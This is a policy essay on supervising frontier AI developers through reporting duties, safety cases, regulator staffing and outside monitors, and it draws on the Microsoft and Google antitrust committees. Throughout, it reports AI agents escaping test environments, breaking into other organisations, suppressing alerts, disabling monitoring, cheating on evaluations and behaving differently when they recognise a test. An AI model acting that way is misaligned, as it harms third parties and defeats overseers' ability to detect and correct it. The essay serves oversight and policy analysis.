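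Anthropic has promised two further kinds of report in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety plan it rewrote in February 2026. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets goals for areas such as security and safeguards and promises to grade its own progress publicly. In its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it assesses how dangerous its models are overall, given what they can do and how it protects them.

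The roadmap comes closest to a list of milestones in a supervisory order. Anyone can compare successive versions to see whether a goal has disappeared, become easier or moved to a later date. But Anthropic presents the goals as targets rather than binding commitments, and it grades its own progress. A Risk Report is more useful for checking the company's reasoning. For example, a reader could check whether Anthropic had considered an escape from testing likely before it disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations.

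| Report | Who reads it | What a reader can verify | What a reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 summary of internal risks | California's Office of Emergency Services | Whether it arrived, and whether it fits the published plan and the last summary | The test results behind it |
| EU Model Report | The AI Office | How the company reached its conclusions, partly from samples of test results | Whether the tests were hard enough, and most of what happens before release |
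| Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap | The public | Whether goals or dates have changed | Whether Anthropic really met a goal that it marks as met |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | The public, apart from passages that Anthropic removes | Whether the argument holds together and fits later events | The internal evidence |

None of these reports would give an authority all the fields in the example about stopping agents within ten minutes. The biggest omission is an independently set milestone, because without one a developer can change its goal and its progress report together.

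### Countermeasures

Companies often report activity instead of results because activity is easier to count. X told the Indian government how many posts it had blocked, and Facebook could show that its employees attended training. An AI developer might report 5,000 hours of safety testing or 30 new staff. Such figures help explain a delay, but they do not show that a safeguard works. The order can name one result to report for each milestone, such as the share of staged escapes the developer stopped in time, and allow activity figures only as background.

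Changed definitions are harder to spot, because each report makes sense by itself. Suppose a developer counts every unapproved connection by an agent and reports 12 escapes in one quarter. In the next quarter it counts only connections that reached another company's computer, and reports three. The reported figure falls by three-quarters, although the number of unapproved connections might have stayed at 12 or risen. An authority should set the definition in the order. If it later agrees to a change, the developer should report under both definitions for a year and recalculate its earlier figures. Facebook's switch from checking device makers to collecting their agreement would have been obvious if PwC had been required to test the old control alongside the new one.

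A company can also choose which incidents to mention, and the law sometimes permits omissions. For example, SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it hurts someone, so most of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control would probably not be reportable. An order can define an incident by what the agent did, regardless of harm, and require a complete log that includes near misses. Inspectors can then search randomly chosen test runs for incidents missing from the log.

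Such a check is more likely to find omissions when they are common. If 5 per cent of all runs contain an unlogged incident, an inspector who examines 50 random runs has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If only one run in 1,000 does, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Random checks therefore discourage routine concealment but will usually miss a single serious incident that a company wants to hide. To learn of such an incident, the authority has to rely more on employees who are willing to speak up, and SB 53 gives some of them legal protection.

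Optimistic forecasts need a different remedy, because the person who makes one may be sincere. The company should report what it has finished separately from what it expects to finish, and it should have to correct a forecast between reports. One sentence in an order would cover this:

> If the developer learns that it will probably miss a date, or that an earlier report was wrong, it shall tell the authority within five working days and give the reason.

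A duty like this works only if a company is better off disclosing a problem than hiding it. The officials at SASSA had little to gain by telling the court in April 2016 that they would fail, and they could still hope that a solution would appear. If an authority fines companies for every late milestone, they will soon stop reporting delays. It can get more candid reports by granting reasonable extensions to companies that warn it early and keeping its heaviest penalties for those that hide problems.

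## What regulators do not know and cannot judge

Even if a developer sends an honest and complete progress report, the authority might be unable to tell whether the developer's agents can escape. The authority may lack facts that the developer has, or it may have the facts but not the skill to interpret them. Sometimes nobody knows the answer yet, including the developer.

| What is missing | Example | Who has it now | What would supply it |
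|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | How many agents left the test environment last quarter | The developer | Reports, inspections and interviews with staff |
| Skill | Whether a monitor that stops 38 of 40 staged escapes is good enough | The developer's engineers and some outside specialists | Hiring, training and expert advice |
| Knowledge that nobody has | Whether the next model will behave the same way when it isn't being tested | No one | Research |

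Regulators can lack both the facts that a developer has and the skill to interpret them. An authority that confuses these two problems can waste a lot of effort, for example by demanding test logs that nobody in its office can read, or by hiring specialists to analyse incidents that the developer hasn't disclosed.

### Facts that stay inside the company

California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with material that was already public, including its own blog posts. He says the rest was redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, describing selected security incidents in general terms. He also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

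OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, by contrast, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the behaviour of its models, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

No court has decided who is right, but the two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI chose what went into the reports it has published since July, and readers can learn a good deal about one attack from them. Bonta wanted a full list of incidents, which a company can withhold while publishing a great deal about one of them. He did obtain the total, more than 80 losses of control, but without the details his office can't tell whether these were versions of the same fault, which one repair might fix, or different faults.

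The European Commission had a similar problem even though companies were reporting incidents to it. Commissioner Virkkunen said in November that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She told journalists that others besides OpenAI and Anthropic had also had incidents, ECO reports. In October she had mentioned Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico. Complete answers from OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore not have given the Commission a full picture.

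Companies file incident reports one at a time, after noticing an event and deciding that it meets the legal definition. The reports don't usually give the number of tests run, so officials can't calculate how often tests go wrong. The complete log and test counts described in the previous section would let them do so.

### Why internal use gives no outward sign

In January 2026, half a year before the escapes became public, Kwon and Casper explained why authorities would find such trouble hard to see. When a company releases a model, regulators can learn about it from users' complaints, researchers' tests, press coverage and competitors' analysis, whatever the company chooses to disclose. They have none of these sources for a model that only the company's own staff use.

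An internal model may also be more dangerous than the released version. Internally, companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Staff can give an internal model powers that no customer's chatbot would have, such as changing the company's code or starting a training run.

Kwon and Casper were writing about models that staff already use for real work, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Their argument also applies to testing, because a test has no outside users. The July attack became visible from outside only after the agents had broken into a company that noticed them.

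Without signals about a model, a regulator may be unable to begin. To show that a law covers the model, an official may need to know how much computing power the developer used to train it, what it can do and what staff use it for. Yet the official often can't demand that information until the law applies. Kwon and Casper cite the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, as an example. It would let the Department of Energy ask developers for code, training data and the model itself, but the department would first have to know which company to ask.

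New York's RAISE Act reduces this difficulty by requiring large developers to register with the state and renew every two years, but the register will list only the companies and not the models they use internally. California's SB 53 has no register. Both laws require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively".

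A supervisory order avoids part of the problem because it names the company, so the authority doesn't have to guess that a certain model exists before asking about it. The authority can demand, on the first day, a list of internal models, the powers staff have given each one, and the safeguards they have switched off.

Regulators in other dangerous industries see the work much earlier. Kwon and Casper note that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at nuclear plants with access to monitoring data, and that drug companies give the FDA detailed trial plans before testing begins. They accept that AI developers may have a legitimate concern that inspectors could leak trade secrets, but point out that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already handle confidential material.

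The company's employees may be the only other witnesses. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act. The Associated Press's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the European Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and can interview a company's staff during an investigation. An interviewer can ask whether anyone saw a particular alert and what they did about it, details that a written report might leave out.

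### Who can interpret the facts

The EU has the strongest legal powers over these models but few people to use them. The Commission's unit for the most capable models had 37 officials when its enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the number at 36. The New York Times put it at about 40 in late September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Associated Press reported at the end of July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, but this figure is probably the size of the unit itself, since 38 new members would have roughly doubled it.

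The whole AI Office has about 145 staff, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, and supervising the most capable models would probably take more than 150. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Its current head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecommunications policy, but no direct experience in AI safety.

These numbers look less hopeless when compared with the work that a supervisory order would create. If the authority reviewed six developers' plans every four months, it would have 18 reviews a year. Forty people working only on these reviews could spend about 27 person-months on each (40 × 12 ÷ 18). In practice the unit also has to deal with dozens of other companies, and with biological weapons and mass manipulation as well as escaped agents. It is also unclear from the staff numbers how many people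 could examine a monitoring system and find its weak points. According to the New York Times, as Uuk reports it, the AI Office is still building the technical knowledge it needs for enforcement.

Britain's AI Security Institute has technical staff and tests models before release, but it has no regulatory powers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute has more than three times the staff of CAISI, its American counterpart, and almost six times the funding. It also reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

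The American body is a small office in the Commerce Department, recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That implies a British budget of about $80 million a year, but Transformer's comparison implies less than $60 million. The two comparisons may use different years or exchange rates.

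CAISI has problems besides funding. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Outsiders now find it hard to judge the agency's skill, because it may have found weaknesses that nobody is allowed to disclose. Developers have no legal duty to act on its findings.

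Brussels and Washington both struggle to compete with AI companies' pay. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House committee that the experts CAISI needed could easily earn more elsewhere, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Obernolte, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, has a separate bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year, though he thinks it will need closer to $100 million. Companies and governments are recruiting from the same small group of people. Paul Christiano, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, was CAISI's head of AI safety in July, and OpenAI's Foundation appointed him to its board in September.

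### What the developer does not know either

More staff at the regulator would not help with facts the developer has missed. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face. In late September it disclosed that a later review had found its agents interacting in unexpected ways with U.S. Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission websites, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

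Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the July attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. If employees saw the signs and ignored them, a duty to report could have led the company to disclose them. If nobody saw them, the company had nothing to report and needed better ways of detecting an escape.

Detection is becoming less reliable. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring, according to Bonta, as quoted by the Associated Press. A month without alerts could therefore mean either that no agent escaped or that one disabled the alerts before escaping.

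A related weakness of tests is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, warned that models might change their behaviour strategically to pass evaluations. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests in which an agent could try to escape, and it never does. If the agent behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary work, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that it tries in fewer than 0.3 per cent of runs (3 ÷ 1,000). Now suppose the agent recognised 900 of the tests and behaved carefully only in those. Only the other 100 show how it normally behaves, and from them the developer can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 3 per cent (3 ÷ 100). The developer can't simply ignore the 900, because it doesn't know which ones they were.

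An agent may also cheat on a test instead of doing the task. Stan reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation. A high score from such a model may reflect its skill at cheating rather than at the task.

Research might produce tests that models can't distinguish from ordinary work, or ways to examine what happens inside a model instead of relying on its behaviour. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues expected developers would increasingly need evidence about what happens inside their models, but noted that even the developers did not yet understand the models well enough to supply it.

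A court or regulator can order research, but it can't ensure that the research will find an answer. The FDA faces the same limit with confirmatory drug trials, where it can set the completion date but not the result. An order could similarly require an AI developer to study whether its models recognise when they are being tested, and to report the findings by a set date. Until the question is answered, the order can restrict activities that would be safe only if the answer were favourable, such as running agents with their safeguards switched off.

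### A report of 95 per cent coverage

Suppose a developer reports that its monitoring system covers 95 per cent of agent runs, where a run is one agent's attempt at a task from start to finish. The developer calculated the figure from its logs, but 20 per cent of runs never enter the logs, perhaps because researchers start them on machines not connected to the logging system. The monitor reads the logs, so it misses all of those runs. True coverage is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, or 76 per cent.

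The developer logs 8,000 of its 10,000 monthly runs and monitors 7,600. A regulator who takes the report at face value will think that 500 runs went unmonitored, when 2,400 did. The danger could be greater if researchers use the unlogged machines for their most experimental work.

The regulator's problem depends on who knows about the missing runs. If the developer's engineers know about them but the report leaves them out, the regulator lacks information. If the report gives both totals in an appendix but no official notices that they conflict with the headline figure, the regulator lacks the skill to interpret the report. If nobody at the developer has noticed the missing runs, neither side knows about them, but finding them may take a week of checking rather than new science.

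An inspector who chose runs at random from the log would never discover that some runs were missing from it. The previous section's random checks therefore work only if the inspector chooses from a list that doesn't depend on the log. The software that assigns work to machines usually keeps its own record, and the finance department knows how much computing time the company used. If the machines spent 50,000 hours running agents and the logs cover only 40,000, a fifth of the computing time is missing from the logs.

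The inspector could also have researchers start 20 ordinary runs without telling the monitoring team, and then look for them in the log. If each run has a 20 per cent chance of going unlogged, all 20 will appear only about 1 per cent of the time (0.8²⁰). This test could still fail if one team is responsible for all the unlogged runs and the inspector doesn't choose anyone from it, so the count of computing time is a useful second check. An order could require both sets of figures:

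> The developer shall report how many agent runs it started, how many it logged and how many it monitored, and shall explain any difference between these figures and its records of computing time.

### Making the developer argue that its system is safe

A regulator has to think of a question before it can order a developer to answer it. A *safety case* leaves more of this work to the developer. Buhl and colleagues define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Before a major decision, such as whether to start a training run or release a model, the developer writes the safety case and a reviewer examines it. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. In Britain and elsewhere, regulators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical sites have used safety cases, and may refuse a licence if the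 case is inadequate.

Unlike a safety plan, which covers all of a company's models, a safety case covers one system in one setting and also has to justify the plan. A developer can show that it followed its plan by proving that it isolated its test machines, but in a safety case it must also explain why isolating them is enough.

A safety case has four parts, illustrated here with an invented case for a test environment.

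| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | One named model, no more than 200 agents at a time, in the environment as it stood on 1 March; a new case is due if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools |
| Objective | Less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that an agent spends more than ten minutes on an outside computer without approval |
| Argument | An agent may get out, but the monitor will detect it and stop it within ten minutes |
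| Evidence | The monitor stopped the agent in time in all 40 staged escapes |

When the case is laid out like this, a reviewer can find a flaw in it without knowing how the monitor works. A monitor that fails about 7 per cent of the time could still pass 40 tests out of 40. If the developer expects even one real escape a year, the evidence can't support an objective of 1 in 1,000. The developer needs far more tests, a second independent safeguard or a less ambitious objective. The case also omits the possibility that an agent could turn the monitor off, which has happened at OpenAI.

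Buhl and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make: that the model is not capable of causing serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, that it would reliably choose not to cause harm, or that other AI systems have verified that it is safe. They expected early safety cases to rely on the first, because developers already had tests for capability, and they thought the methods behind the others were not yet well established. After July 2026, OpenAI could hardly argue that its best agents are unable to break into another company. For containment, the developers of the strongest models now have to rely on the less established arguments.

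The same paper lists conditions that make safety cases preferable to specific rules. Some resemble those Coglianese and Lazer gave for ordering a firm to make a plan: experts can't say with confidence which measures work, and developers know much more than regulators. Buhl and colleagues add three more conditions: rules are slow to change, the risk is high, and there are only a few developers, which can afford the cost. They thought most of these conditions probably held for frontier AI, but noted that experts disagreed about how great the risk was.

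Buhl and colleagues consider a capable reviewer essential. The developer knows more than the regulator, which is a reason to make the developer write the safety case but also a reason to doubt that the regulator can find the mistakes in it. Buhl and colleagues advise governments not to rely too heavily on safety cases until reviewers have enough expertise. In the meantime, a provisional body could gain experience by commenting on cases without making decisions.

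The loss of a British Nimrod reconnaissance plane shows what can happen without good review. In September 2006 the plane caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had completed its safety case only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the danger. The people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the case largely as paperwork.

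Critics have long warned that safety cases can give false assurance. According to Buhl and colleagues, there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Serious accidents are rare in the industries that use safety cases, so it is hard to measure whether they prevent any.

### Can a regulator judge a plan that it could not have written?

A sceptic could argue that supervisory orders contradict themselves. Authorities order plans because they don't know enough to write rules, but then they don't know enough to judge the plans either. The American meat inspectors who could not judge the design of a plant's plan are an example.

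The usual reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone with a pencil can check that 83 × 97 is correct. Courts rely on this difference when they judge technical disputes. Mr Justice Garnham could not have designed an air-quality plan for Britain, but he could see that officials had chosen 2020 partly because their computer model worked in five-year steps. He could also compare the plan's assumption about diesel cars with road test results.

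Garnham had help that a regulator reading a developer's plan might not have. ClientEarth argued against the government in court, the evidence included officials' internal emails, and others had already measured what diesel cars emit on the road. An authority can recreate some of these conditions by demanding the internal documents behind a plan and comparing the plan with those of other developers. If five developers cut the network connection during their riskiest tests and a sixth doesn't, an official without special training can ask the sixth why.

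A containment plan is harder to verify than a calculation such as 83 × 97, because the developer is claiming that its agents will find no way out. One successful escape disproves that claim, and a non-specialist can usually understand the escape once somebody has demonstrated it. No comparably short check can prove the claim true, because a reviewer would have to consider every route, including ones that no human has thought of but a more capable agent might discover. Checking therefore helps an authority more in rejecting bad plans than in approving good ones.

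Checking a plan also takes a lot of work. Buhl and colleagues point out that a regulator that uses safety cases may do less work at the start than one that writes specific rules, but has to judge each case individually. An understaffed authority that orders plans because it has no time to write rules may have even less time to read the plans.

The objection is therefore strongest against an authority that approves a developer's whole plan and leaves it in force indefinitely. An authority with limited skill can still send back a plan with missing items, inconsistent figures or evidence too weak for its claims. It should approve more sparingly, for one model in one test environment and for a few months at a time. A wrong approval could still let an agent escape during those months, so the authority should keep the ban on tests without safeguards until someone able to attack the environment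 has tried to break out of it and failed.

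## Outside experts who check the plan and the reports

Courts and regulators that lack the skill to judge a containment plan can bring in several kinds of outside expert. How much the public can rely on an expert depends mostly on who chose the expert, who pays, what the expert is allowed to see, and who reads the findings first.

| Kind of expert | Who usually chooses | Who usually pays | What the expert may see | Who receives the findings |
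|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special master | The judge | The parties, in shares that the judge sets | Whatever evidence the judge's order covers | The judge |
| Monitor | The court or regulator, or the company with its approval | The company | Records, staff and premises, as the order defines them | The court or regulator |
| Technical committee | The judge, from the parties' nominees | The company | Source code, documents and engineers | The plaintiffs, who report to the judge |
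| Auditor | The company | The company | What the contract or the auditing standard requires | The company first, then the regulator or the public |
| Embedded evaluator | The company | The company, or the evaluator's own donors | Internal systems, much as an employee sees them | The company and the public, often after redactions |

A special master can hold hearings and take evidence but can't make the judge's decisions. In 1997 a trial judge appointed Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, to propose findings on the facts and the law in a dispute about Microsoft's Windows. An appeals court ended the appointment in 1998 because the judge had to decide those questions. In an AI case, a special master could explain how an agent got out of a test environment, but the judge would have to decide whether the developer had disobeyed the order.

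Regulators face similar limits. In its own case against Microsoft, the European Commission ordered the company to pay for a monitoring trustee with independent access to its documents, staff and source code. An EU court struck down that requirement in 2007 because the Commission could not give such powers to an outsider or make Microsoft bear the cost. The Commission can now appoint experts to evaluate an AI model, but it would probably still need the developer's consent to install a permanent trustee at the developer's expense, perhaps given as one of the developer's binding commitments.

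### Microsoft's Technical Committee

The American antitrust judgment against Microsoft is probably the closest precedent for supervising an AI developer. For more than eight years, a court oversaw Microsoft as it wrote technical documents that only it could produce.

Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. The judgment of November 2002 imposed a list of duties on the company but did not break it up. Section III.E required Microsoft to license its communications protocols so that other companies' servers could work with Windows PCs. These protocols are the rules by which a Windows PC and a Windows server exchange messages, for example to log a user in. A licence was of little use without an accurate description of the protocols, so Microsoft had to write one.

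The judgment also set up a Technical Committee of three software experts. The plaintiffs (the U.S. Department of Justice and a group of states) chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid all three, gave them an office on its campus and had to let them read source code and question employees. The committee hired engineers to do the testing and reported to the plaintiffs.

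Nobody could use the committee's findings as evidence in court or make its members testify. That probably made Microsoft's staff more open with the committee, but it also meant the plaintiffs would have had to prove any breach with other evidence.

*U.S. Antitrust Case*, Microsoft's list of filings, includes a nomination to the committee in January 2003 and joint status reports from July and October that year. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly received these reports and held regular hearings on them. In a later report, the U.S. Department of Justice and the other plaintiffs described their enforcement work, and Microsoft described its compliance in a separate section. Neither side necessarily endorsed the other's section. The judge could therefore compare two accounts of the same months, one of them based on the work of engineers who had tested the documents.

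Those engineers could find faults that a judge could not. Suppose a document lists four pieces of information in a server's reply to a login request, but a real Windows server sends five. The document would look complete to a lawyer, but an engineer who wrote a program from it alone and connected that program to a Windows PC would find that the login failed. The committee's engineers built prototypes this way and also tested whether the documents matched the software's behaviour. They recorded each fault as a "technical documentation issue", and the parties told the judge how many were open and how many Microsoft had closed.

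The committee had found faults in Microsoft's documents, but by early 2006 the plaintiffs were concerned that Microsoft could not use that work to improve them in a reasonable time, according to a joint report filed that year by the U.S. Department of Justice and the other parties. Microsoft had offered to show licensees the source code of its server software at no extra cost. Source code shows exactly what a program does, but the reader has to work out which parts matter. The parties then agreed on a new plan and on the need to extend the protocol section of the judgment.

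Under the new plan, Microsoft rewrote the documents to a specification it had agreed on with the committee and with Craig Hunt, an expert working for California and its allies. The specification had three templates, one for each type of protocol. Microsoft delivered the documents in batches, each with its own milestone. In spring 2007 the committee planned to give Microsoft its testing tool, as Microsoft reported in *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2007). That would let the company catch faults before the committee did. An authority should be more careful about sharing its tests with an AI developer, which could train its agents to pass them.

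The committee's first look at the next batches was encouraging. A joint report in *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2007) noted that Microsoft was maintaining the quality of earlier batches and keeping up with newly reported faults, but warned that nobody could judge their quality conclusively without much more testing. The parties reported in *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2008) that Microsoft had delivered the last batch of the original schedule by early 2008. By then Microsoft also had to cover a new version of Windows Server, and it later had to write another set of documents explaining how the protocols worked together.

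When that set began to arrive, the committee moved engineers from building prototypes to reading the documents, and it found faults at a higher rate. A rising count can therefore mean that the documents are getting worse or that more people are looking. Suppose ten engineers find 100 faults in one month and 20 engineers find 160 in the next. The total has risen by 60 per cent, but the average per engineer has fallen from ten to eight. A judge who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that the documents were getting worse. An authority that counts weaknesses in a test environment should also ask how many hours people spent searching, how serious each weakness is and how long it has been open.

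The judgment was due to expire in November 2007, but in 2006 the parties agreed to extend the protocol section to November 2009. In January 2008 the judge extended most of Microsoft's other duties to the states to the same date. She blamed the unexpected delay in the documentation and said the extension was not a punishment. A further extension took the judgment to May 2011. In the final months, the committee and Microsoft concentrated on faults that had been open for more than 180 days. The U.S. Department of Justice and the other parties said this took both of them a great deal of time.

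Microsoft was slow, but the two sides also did not agree on what a good document should look like until more than three years after the judgment. Each round of testing found new faults, and Windows kept changing. An AI developer's systems change much faster than Windows did, so an order would need to define an adequate safeguard from the start, as the workable draft tries to do. It should also treat open faults more strictly, because an open escape route could let agents into another company's computers, while an error in a Microsoft document could cost a competitor sales. The developer should have to stop the affected tests until it has closed the route.

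### Google's committee

The court that found Google had an illegal monopoly in internet search has ordered a similar committee. Judge Amit Mehta explained his remedies in September 2025 and entered the final judgment in December. Google must share some of its search data and search services with qualifying competitors. The committee advises on which competitors qualify and how to protect users' privacy when Google shares the data.

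According to the opinion reprinted by Picker (2025) in *Antitrust*, the judgment lasts six years and its provisions on the committee took effect at once. But the judge did not appoint the committee's first three members until 21 January 2026. The Justice Department had nominated Tammy Savage as chair, a group of states had nominated Gerry Campbell, and Google had nominated John Abowd, a professor, according to PYMNTS. They could not begin work until they had signed agreements on their services, confidentiality and protection from lawsuits. Negotiating these with Google and the plaintiffs took until 30 March, almost four months after the judgment.

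The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) describes how the members set up a legal entity, hired a financial controller and a head of human resources, and started looking for other staff. On 2 April the plaintiffs forwarded the members' request to interview a Google employee who understood security standards. By 4 May Google still hadn't named the person, and an agreement on access to source code and algorithms was also unfinished.

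The judge later approved two more members, a Yale professor and a technology executive, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*. In June he decided that Google should get more information about the committee, May (2026) reported in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*. In mid-August the parties were still negotiating over who would cover the legal risks of the committee's staff, so it is too early to tell how well the committee judges technical questions.

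Judge Mehta had expected the committee to take a year to set up. That may be acceptable in a six-year judgment about search, but an AI developer's containment plan could be badly out of date within a year. An authority could save much of this time by preparing standard contracts in advance and keeping a list of experts who have already passed security checks.

The Google judgment also guards against delay, because its restrictions on Google's contracts took effect on 3 February 2026, while the committee was still negotiating its terms. The workable draft's ban on tests without safeguards would provide the same protection in an AI order.

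### Investigating the July incident

AI developers have begun to give outsiders access, but mostly on terms they set themselves. The non-profit METR carried out the best-known investigation, with help from a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact the report, but it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they marked it.

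Their 91-page report was the fullest account of the incident when it came out in August. However, The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the whole two months, but in less depth.

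That limit matters for the California lawsuit because the warning signs OpenAI allegedly missed date from the weeks before the attack, a period the outsiders mostly did not examine. Under a supervisory order, the authority could choose the period, and the investigators could ask for more time if the evidence led them further back.

Around 1,200 agents had taken part, and the investigators thought they could not read all the records by hand in the time available, so they also depended on AI. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hacking, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident they would have caught one. Hjalmar Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. Investigators could reduce this problem by using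 another company's model and reading a random sample themselves.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

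Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic has also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is doing the work. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that any embedded evaluators have started there, but it let one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spend three weeks attacking its system for monitoring agents. The two found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

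The White House Accord calls for each of its six signatories to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The voluntary accord is one page long, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Press accounts do not specify what the auditors may see or who else will read their reports.

Legislators want to make outside checks compulsory. Illinois' Senate Bill 315 relies on annual audits, though none appears to have begun. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House, would require yearly audits and, for the largest developers, checks by licensed verification bodies. The auditor could see all the records, systems and staff it reasonably needed, but the developer could require it to work on site and could restrict copying and note-taking.

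A verification body would judge whether safeguards, including those for internal use, were adequate, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. It would also have to disclose any limits on its access.

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the first assessments might not start until the middle of 2028. The government would have until the end of June 2027 to write the licensing rules, and the developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire a verification body.

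| Outside check | Access | Independence from the developer | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's investigation at OpenAI | Six days on site, mostly about one week of events | Unpaid, but OpenAI set the terms | Finished in August |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to a risk team's, with some exclusions | Unpaid; Anthropic can redact but not veto | Under way |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish | Under way |
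| Accenture at Anthropic | Not settled | Anthropic pays and is a business partner | Early stage |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Not announced | Not announced | No announced start |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Not public | Each company hires its own | Due by 31 December |
| Yearly auditor (FRONTIER Act) | All that is reasonably necessary, under security rules | The fee could not depend on the result | Not law |
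| Licensed verification body (FRONTIER Act) | Unredacted records, systems and staff | Needs a government licence | Not law |

### Who should pay

An auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to please it. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

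The best evidence on how to pay outside experts comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had other people repeat some of the measurements, and later paid auditors more for accurate work. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

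The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the central fund alone achieved. A chimney measurement is also easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI monitor. Still, the experiment suggests that an authority should choose the expert and control the payments, even if the developer supplies the money. The FRONTIER Act would ban fees that depend on the result but would let developers choose among the licensed bodies. With only a few very large customers, those bodies might compete by being lenient.

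A company can also use pay to weaken experts it didn't choose. PYMNTS reports that Google wanted the committee's members to work part time, at rates closer to those of expert witnesses. Google may have just thought the positions were too expensive. Either way, an order should set the pay in advance, because a committee that has to negotiate with the company it supervises starts late.

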